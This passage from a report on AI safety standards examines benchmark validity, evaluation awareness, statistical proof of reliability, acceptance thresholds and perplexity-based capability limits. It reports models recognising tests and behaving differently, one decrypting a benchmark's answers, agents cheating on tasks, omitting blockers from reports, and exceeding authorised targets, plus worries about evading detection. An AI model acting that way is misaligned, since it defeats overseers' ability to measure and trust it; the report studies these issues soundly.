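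3. Refusal: the chatbot declines the request.
4. A judge's label: a program marks the response "refused" or "complied".

The published score is the share of responses labeled "refused". Three steps separate it from the poisonings, and each step can go wrong.

Judges make mistakes, like the MLCommons judge that flagged more than a third of safe responses as unsafe. Whether a chatbot refuses is also different from whether its output is harmful. It may apologise and then supply a harmful recipe anyway, or comply but give a recipe that doesn't work. It may also answer safely without refusing, for example by explaining which household chemicals people should never mix.

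The hardest step to check is whether a harmful output leads to real harm. A recipe for poison may be in any chemistry textbook, and the person asking for it may be writing a crime novel. A real poisoner could ask five innocent-looking questions that no benchmark would count as harmful.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm. Peak acceleration in a helmet test is also a proxy, but researchers could check whether helmets worked by studying injured cyclists. Yu and colleagues found few safety benchmarks with a comparable link to the real world. One exception, MEDFAIR, ties its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

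There are no injuries from AI catastrophes to study. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asked whether the first version of Anthropic's safety levels, which sort models by how dangerous their capabilities are, was a valid measurement of catastrophic risk. One worry was that Anthropic's definition considered models one at a time, while several models that each fall below the threshold might exceed it together.

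### What 210 benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks to see how common such problems are. They searched major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, plus a library of preprints, for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They used Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, so tests of discrimination counted. They then read the abstracts and kept English-language papers that introduced a safety benchmark.

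Two of the researchers tried out the coding scheme on ten items and compared their labels. Then one researcher coded each benchmark and another checked the result. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, but the researchers continued to 210 to make sure.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented risks, with predefined tests | 170 (81%) | Toxic language; a fixed list of jailbreaks |
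| Expected risks that researchers don't fully understand | 33 | Programs that search for new jailbreaks |
| Risks known in other fields but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | Distribution shift |
| Risks nobody had foreseen | 2 | Unexpected behaviour when several models interact |

Technical standards normally test only for predefined risks. The helmet rule does the same, and its drop test isn't expected to discover new hazards. This becomes a problem when people treat a good score as evidence of safety in general, which most of the benchmarks do little to discourage. Only 72 of the 210 explicitly documented what they miss. About two-thirds (143) relied on single exchanges with a model, which cannot reveal a harm that builds up over weeks, such as a companion chatbot isolating a teenager.

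The scoring is a more serious problem for a standard, because risk combines probability with severity and most benchmarks measure neither well. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. In the rest, a crude joke and a usable weapon recipe can each count as one failure. Only 14 of the 36 justified their levels, by citing earlier research, industry standards or companies' usage policies. The other 22 relied on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's ratings, or gave no reason.

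These percentages describe the 210 benchmarks and may not hold for all safety benchmarks. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find the kinds of problem, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. Still, the gaps are so large that a different search would probably not reverse the conclusions.

### From a score to a number of failures

A failure rate becomes more useful when someone combines it with how often people send the prompts in question:

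failures per day = failure rate on risky prompts × share of conversations with a risky prompt × conversations per day

Suppose a chatbot has a benchmark score of 1%, meaning it fails on 1% of risky prompts, and people hold 100 million conversations with it a day. If one conversation in 10,000 contains one risky prompt, the chatbot fails 100 times a day (0.01 × 0.0001 × 100,000,000). With the same benchmark score, it fails 1,000 times a day if one conversation in 1,000 contains a risky prompt, and once a day if one in a million does.

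Yu and colleagues did a similar calculation with real data. On a benchmark called AIR 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, refused about the same share of requests for sexual content (82.6%) as of requests involving violence or extremism (84.7%). But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots, sexual content was far more common than violence or extremism (5.93% against 0.79%). Multiplying each category's failure rate by its prevalence gives failures involving sexual content in about 1.03% of all prompts and failures involving violence or extremism in about 0.12%, more than an eightfold difference.

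The calculation assumes that real prompts are as hard to refuse as the test prompts. It also assumes that WildChat's users resemble other users, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge may be false. Deliberate attackers are even harder to include because they can keep trying until something works.

Estimating harm from a failure rate requires further assumptions. For copyright, Yu and colleagues imagined a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten prompts a day, or 3.65 million prompts a year. They assumed that 1% of prompts are jailbreak attempts, that 1% of those attempts extract protected text, and that one in 1,000 successful attempts leads to a lawsuit. With a typical American damages award of about $31,600, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year. But awards vary widely, and the estimate would be near $100 with an unusually small award and near $1 million with an unusually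 large one.

The lawsuit rate is a rough guess. It is the number of copyright cases filed in US federal courts in a year divided by an estimate of the takedown notices that one database receives in a year, and a takedown notice is not a chatbot failure. The result is presented only as an illustration, but it does show that a benchmark provides only one part of the calculation, the success rate. The committee would have to get everything else from other sources, and courts publish no standard damages amounts for harms such as self-harm or manipulation.

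### Capability under another name

A safety score can also reflect a model's general capability rather than its safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

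The correlation matters less for a product standard than for research. If a chatbot gives fewer wrong drug doses because it knows more medicine, patients are safer, even if the improvement didn't come from safety research. The correlation becomes a problem when a test meant to measure one hazard mostly measures something else.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that had technical problems or barely separated the models, and compared the rankings. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes a question much like this: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their scores on reasoning tests more closely than on other bias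 tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

Desai and colleagues' results only partly support Ren and colleagues. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks for the same concept, but for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. Tests of refusal and of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) measured something distinct, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A standard would need both tests, because a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusal.

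Different tests of the same safety concept often ranked models differently, so a company allowed to choose its own bias test could pick one on which its product scores well. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, and benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to group together.

Weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad. Doctors rate newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. A total safety score could be useful in the same way, but it cannot show which hazard a product handles badly.

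Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined one such total, from the widely used HELM Safety suite, in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. The suite has four sets of prompts that might measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which leaves little room to tell good models from better ones. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%.

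HarmBench seems to measure more than one tendency to refuse. Stewart and colleagues took the results of 81 models on 398 prompts, hid a fifth of them, and predicted the hidden results. Three numbers per model worked clearly better than one, which should have been enough if HarmBench measured a single tendency. The three numbers cover direct requests, requests placed in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. About a quarter of the prompts are about copyright, so two models could get the same score although one refuses to reproduce song lyrics and the other refuses to give weapon recipes. The result holds for these 81 models, many of them closely related, and might differ for others.

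### When a model recognises the test

Language models can often detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model's score is misleading if the model then behaves differently from how it would in use. Helmet tests don't have this problem because a helmet cannot detect the drop rig, so it performs the same there as on a road.

In the simplest cases, the model cheats. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

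Models' awareness that they are being tested has risen quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put it at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost none to near the American level within months. Counting only the cases in which a model writes that it may be in a test underestimates awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that awareness in its Mythos 5 model was significant and "not always verbalized".

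Developers now cover models' awareness of being tested in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of test transcripts, these readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures and objects that the card gives little idea of how the choices changed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the test results make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

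OpenAI's cards have similar caveats. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to the card for the next version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It does fit Hobbhahn's report that suppressing awareness increased covert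 harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem) notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

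These findings can all be true if a model's behavior depends on what it infers the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports something similar for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning treated the request as someone testing its limits.

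So a laboratory cannot correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested by adding a fixed margin to the score. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists possible remedies, such as making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of training data and suppressing the awareness. None guarantees that the next model won't recognise the test.

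Good results can be a reason for concern. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, wrote in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers ordinary pre-release tests unable to determine whether this has happened, since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Acceptance thresholds are normally based on the assumption that a better result means a better product. If METR is right, that assumption can fail for the most capable models.

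### CAISI's open questions

Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, set out what CAISI, the US government's testing centre, did not yet know how to do. In their view, many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. Their questions fall into three groups:

- What do current tests measure, and do the results carry over to real use? How can an evaluator judge a benchmark's quality from public information, detect test questions in the training data, or check a language model that acts as judge?
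- How should people interpret results? The open points include how to estimate uncertainty, which human or non-AI baseline to use, how to compare or combine different tests, and what a report must disclose.
- How can researchers measure effects in the field? They need repeatable ways to track what happens to users over time, to find out whether a safeguard caused an improvement, and to involve the public and experts in each subject.

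If the first standards cover how to run and report a test, this list is compatible with NIST's view that methods and metrics for testing AI are ready for standardisation. A standard could already require error margins and a description of the judge. Naming a benchmark whose score reliably predicts harm would have to wait for field studies that Keller and colleagues say evaluators often neglect.

### What benchmarks are good for

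Benchmarks do find real faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent that substantially reduced these omissions. These tests measure the harm fairly directly, because an agent that fails to mention a missing file in a test would mislead a customer by doing the same thing. Testers can often observe an agent's damaging act itself, but with a chatbot they have to guess what a reader will do with the text.

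Safety benchmarks also make comparisons repeatable. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Giving both models the same test removes many of the differences that spoil comparisons between laboratories. The models may still differ in how often they recognise the test, so the 0% result is better evidence of improvement than of how GPT-6 Astra will behave in use.

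Failing a safety benchmark is more informative than passing it, because one clear failure proves that a fault exists, while a pass covers only the prompts that the benchmark's designers thought of.

Many of the defects can be fixed. Researchers created over-refusal tests because refusal tests rewarded excessive caution. AIR 2024 takes its list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and its developers checked the automatic judge against human judgments. Yu and colleagues still fault it for using single exchanges and giving no error margins, but a new version could change both. They also suggest borrowing safety factors from engineering, so that a committee would assume real failure rates are some multiple of the measured ones.

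Better test prompts may improve safety benchmarks the most. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly on difficult requests from real users, and reported that it gave safer answers and fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside laboratory would struggle to repeat this test because the most realistic prompts are in private conversations that only the developer can read.

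## How much evidence shows that an AI system is safe enough?

Even with realistic prompts and a judge that never made mistakes, a standards committee would still have to choose an acceptance threshold, such as one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations, and a laboratory would have to show that a product meets it. With bicycle helmets, only choosing the threshold was hard, because a few drops onto an anvil show whether a helmet keeps peak acceleration below 300 g. When failures are rare, showing that a system meets the threshold is also hard, because a laboratory may test it for months without seeing a failure and then has to work out how much that result proves.

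### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

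*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a chatbot answers n test prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of such prompts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 prompts, that is about 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If a system gives no unsafe answers to the 264 unmodified requests in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the tester can be 95% confident only that its unsafe rate is below about 1.1%. That figure is well above the 0.1% limit for the benchmark's top grade.

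A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Good products can also fail such a test. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the laboratory requires 3,000 clean trials, a chatbot that fails only once in 10,000 trials on average still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. If its developer repairs the fault, the repaired chatbot is a new system and the laboratory has to start the trials again.

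### From thousands of trials to millions of hours

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures, measured per hour for safety functions that run continuously and per demand for those that act only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculated the failure-free record needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets each limit.

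| Level | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10⁻² | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

A laboratory could manage 30,000 demands, but 300 million hours is about 34,000 years for a single machine.

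The rule of three also applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's calculation that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. The RAND report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

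The difficulty of showing safety through testing predates self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. If the software just met that limit, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

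They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to record how quickly a program improves as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when other researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ruling out rare joint failures would take as much testing as a single program would need.

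Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument in the same year. Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". The software itself may be much more reliable than testers can show.

Standards bodies dealt with this gap long before AI. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for a safety function but recommends development methods for the software instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate that it meets its share of the target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, found that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective. He warned that a manufacturer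 who only follows the standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would reach 300 million in three days, but only after its release. Those conversations also count as evidence only if the formula's assumptions hold.

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote for engineers who were tempted to put a product's operating hours into the formula and read off a safety level. In one of their examples, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 requires. The logs support the claim only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the logged ones. In some software, for instance, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. If the old users never typed that combination and a new user occasionally does, the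 logs provide no evidence about the failures that follow.

General-purpose AI rarely meets this condition of stable use. People keep finding new uses for chatbots, so the prompts they send next year will differ from those in the test.

The trials may not be independent either. A set of 3,000 prompts might consist of 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each. If all the wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, the laboratory has effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.1%. Memory carried between runs causes a related problem. Ladkin and Littlewood require software to start each run in a known state, as some reactor protection systems do. A chatbot that begins every conversation afresh nearly meets this requirement, but an agent that keeps notes from earlier jobs does not. Random variation in a model's answers matters less, because the formula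 requires only a constant chance of failure.

The chance of failure changes when a developer replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to a new tool, so a clean record for the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. A company that updates its product every month may never collect 300 million relevant hours on any version.

The formula also applies only if nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. If one prompt in a million gets weapon instructions out of a model, an ordinary user will almost never enter it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it on a forum.

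Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. If a judge misses a share *m* of them, the upper limit after a clean record rises to

*p* ≈ 3/(*n*(1 − *m*))

At the MLCommons judge's miss rate of 16.4%, the 3 becomes about 3.6, and more trials can easily make up the difference. The correction can't be calculated when *m* is unknown. For example, a patient who gets a slightly wrong dose from a chatbot may never find out, and the developer's logs will record the user as satisfied.

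Testers who can estimate how much the prompts overlap and how often the judge misses failures can correct for both. They cannot make a similar correction for new uses, later updates or future attackers, because the test contains no data on them. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test pose a further problem, because their test results may not represent their ordinary behaviour.

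### Other grounds for confidence

Flight software has an excellent safety record, although nobody tested it for a billion hours before its first flight. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software or equipment that failed to meet its specification. They trace the accidents to faulty safety requirements, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The industry achieved this record mainly through code reviews, automated code analysis and ordinary testing.

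A tester can combine prior evidence from such methods with a clean test record. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that a program does not contain a certain fault, and that the fault, if present, would cause a failure in 1 trial in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, 3,000 clean trials would reduce their doubt from 10% to about 0.5%. If the fault would cause a failure only once in a million trials, the same test would leave their doubt at almost 10%, so nearly all the confidence that such a rare fault is absent has to come from the review.

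Showing that an AI system is safe is harder than showing that flight software is. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers trust flight software largely because they understand how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for behaviour that a model has learned. That leaves black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system), which in their view "deliver very low confidence". The developer of a general-purpose model also can't list the hazards, because it doesn't know where customers will use the model.

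One way to avoid relying on the model alone is to limit its operating conditions. Engineers define a region in which the system stays safe, such as a range of temperatures and pressures in a reactor, and use a separate device to keep it there. If a self-driving taxi operates only in one city and in dry weather, its inputs vary less, so its record there is better evidence of its safety under those conditions. Similar limits would make a general chatbot less useful, but they suit a chatbot that only rebooks flights.

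They also recommend guards, simpler components that check what the main one does. A guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If an agent pays invoices, for example, a few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above €500 or to an unknown account, and an engineer can verify those lines completely. No similarly simple code can recognise bad medical advice. Developers could use a second model for that, but Butler and Finelli's problem with voting would then apply. If the main model fails once in 1,000 cases and the guard misses one failure in 1,000, the combination fails once in a million only if the errors are independent, and a prompt that makes the main model fail may well make the guard fail too. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such diversity probably makes a system significantly safer but adds less to confidence in a particular safety claim.

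Monitoring a system in use provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot. A developer can release a product to a few thousand users, watch for failures and expand the release only if the product continues to perform well. Bloomfield and Rushby want designers to plan for errors, with ways to return to normal operation, shut down safely or recover after a loss. Gradual release works where early failures are small and people can repair the damage. It is a poor way to learn whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because a single failure could cause the catastrophe that the test was meant to prevent.

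Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards, diversity or layered defences in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They also stress that moving from everyday reliability to 10⁻⁹ failures an hour takes different engineering methods, rather than more effort with the usual ones. Methods such as guards and layered defences are easier to apply to a finished product than to a model, so a standard that covered only the model would leave most of them out.

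### Value judgements in a pass mark

All of this assumes that the threshold for tolerable risk is already set. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerable risk a social and political choice that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People seem to accept more deaths from cars than from trains or planes. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. If a regulator adopted that ratio, the 275 million miles would become 27.5 billion.

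The EU AI Act sets no number for its "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices that a provider therefore has to make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a judgement about which harms matter more.

Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs. They begin with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate and point out that software that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well because the disease is rare. Three hypothetical products are tested on 10,000 people, of whom 20 have melanoma. Recall is the share of melanomas a product finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right.

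| Product | Melanomas found | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 500 | 94.98% | 90% | 3.5% |
| B | 12 | 50 | 99.42% | 60% | 19.4% |
| Always "no melanoma" | 0 | 0 | 99.80% | 0% | none |

Ranking the products by accuracy puts the useless one first, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless appointment as equally bad. A provider could instead count each missed melanoma as *U* false alarms. Product A's errors then add up to 500 + 2*U* false alarms and product B's to 50 + 8*U*, so A is better if *U* is more than 75. No experiment can determine *U*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such number assumes that someone can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject.

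Combining measures into one score still requires a judgement about how much each one matters. The F-score, for instance, merges precision and recall into one number, with a setting for their relative importance. The setting has a non-linear effect, so an auditor who sees only the final score would struggle to tell what the provider prioritised. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think reporting precision and recall separately makes the provider's priorities easier to see, but the provider then needs a threshold for each.

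The choice of test data matters because melanoma looks different in different populations. A developer can include the right proportions of women and of black patients in the test set but still have very few black women, so the results may not show that the product works poorly for them. Small samples also make the pass mark ambiguous. Product A found 18 of 20 melanomas, a recall of 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the pass mark is 85%, A passes on its measured score but fails if the whole interval has to be above the mark.

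Comparing the software with doctors seems a natural way to set the pass mark, but the provider still has to choose between an average dermatologist and the best one. The pass mark also depends on the software's role. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to do better than dermatologists. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise rely on a family doctor, a lower score may be enough. If the software performs a wholly new procedure, there is no existing practice to compare it with.

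They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across everything the AI Act covers. They expect the harmonised standards to prescribe procedures and leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. This seems right for a horizontal standard. They are also doubtful about standards for single tasks, but the helmet rule gives some reason for hope. The regulator also made a value judgement when it set the 300 g limit without conclusive data. A committee on melanoma software could likewise set a minimum recall and defend it in public, whereas individual providers would make the same judgement with less scrutiny.

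### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In late 2026, leading AI companies discussed a threshold for how capable a model may become. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability *qᵢ* that it gives to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). For *N* tokens,

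log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *qᵢ*

Lower values mean better predictions. A value of 0.69 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

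Perplexity is easy to measure precisely. A test can include millions of tokens, so the statistical error is tiny, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. A laboratory could show in an afternoon whether a model is above or below a limit, whereas a car fleet needs years. But perplexity doesn't measure harm directly, as the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles does, and nobody knows what harm corresponds to a log-perplexity of 0.69. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

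Models may also cross that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about eleven months at the old pace, but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

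Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training (pretraining), when it has only learned to predict text. It doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit based on perplexity would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

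In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that even among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies would work harder on improvements the cap didn't restrict.

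The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 30. If one splits the sentence into 25 tokens and the other into 40, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. The companies would still need to test on the same text and keep it out of all their training data, and OpenAI is unlikely to share its private code for this purpose.

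Developers could also game the measure. Products usually pass tests by scoring well, but a model would stay within this limit by scoring badly, which is easy to arrange. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high and it would stay far from the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, and harder to game than a rule that lets a developer proceed once it has written a convincing safety argument.

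Pachocki's proposal also needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough to lift a limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a new monitor caught all of 300 planted cases, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided real misbehaviour resembled the planted cases.

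## Why is it hard to trace an AI failure to its cause?

Some products will fail whatever threshold a safety standard sets, in the laboratory or after sale. The standard therefore needs a procedure for failures, which usually assumes that somebody can find the cause. An engineer can often work out why a bolt broke. Curved marks on the broken surface point to metal fatigue, while a stretched neck points to too heavy a load. The engineer can also measure the hardness of the steel, pull other bolts from the same batch until they snap, and replace the broken bolt with a stronger one.

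A wrong answer from a language model leaves no broken part to examine, because the model produces it with the same kind of calculation as a right answer. Every chip and line of code may have worked as designed. Agents are harder still to trace because they carry on after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program throws an exception (an error signal) where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently. A bad decision at step 7 may go unnoticed until much later.

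### What counts as a cause

A factor is a cause of a failure if changing it alone would have prevented the failure. This definition separates the causes of failures from factors that only coincide with them. If a shop's AI agent makes most of its mistakes on Mondays, but the same requests would also have gone wrong on a Tuesday, the day is not a cause.

Language models behave partly at random, so a change may make a failure less likely without ruling it out. The effect of changing a factor *X* from *x* to *x′* is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

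effect = P(failure | do(*X* = *x*)) − P(failure | do(*X* = *x′*))

As in the definition of robustness, do(*X* = *x*) means that someone sets *X* to *x*. In a system that always does the same thing under the same conditions, a change that prevents the failure has an effect of 1. With a language model, the effect is usually between 0 and 1.

### A wrong refund

Suppose an online shop accepts returns within 30 days and uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer requests a €200 refund for headphones bought 45 days ago and falsely claims that they arrived last week. The agent searches the shop's documents, finds last year's policy page, which allowed 60 days, and pays the refund. At least seven factors may have contributed to this mistake.

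| Factor | Possible contribution | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
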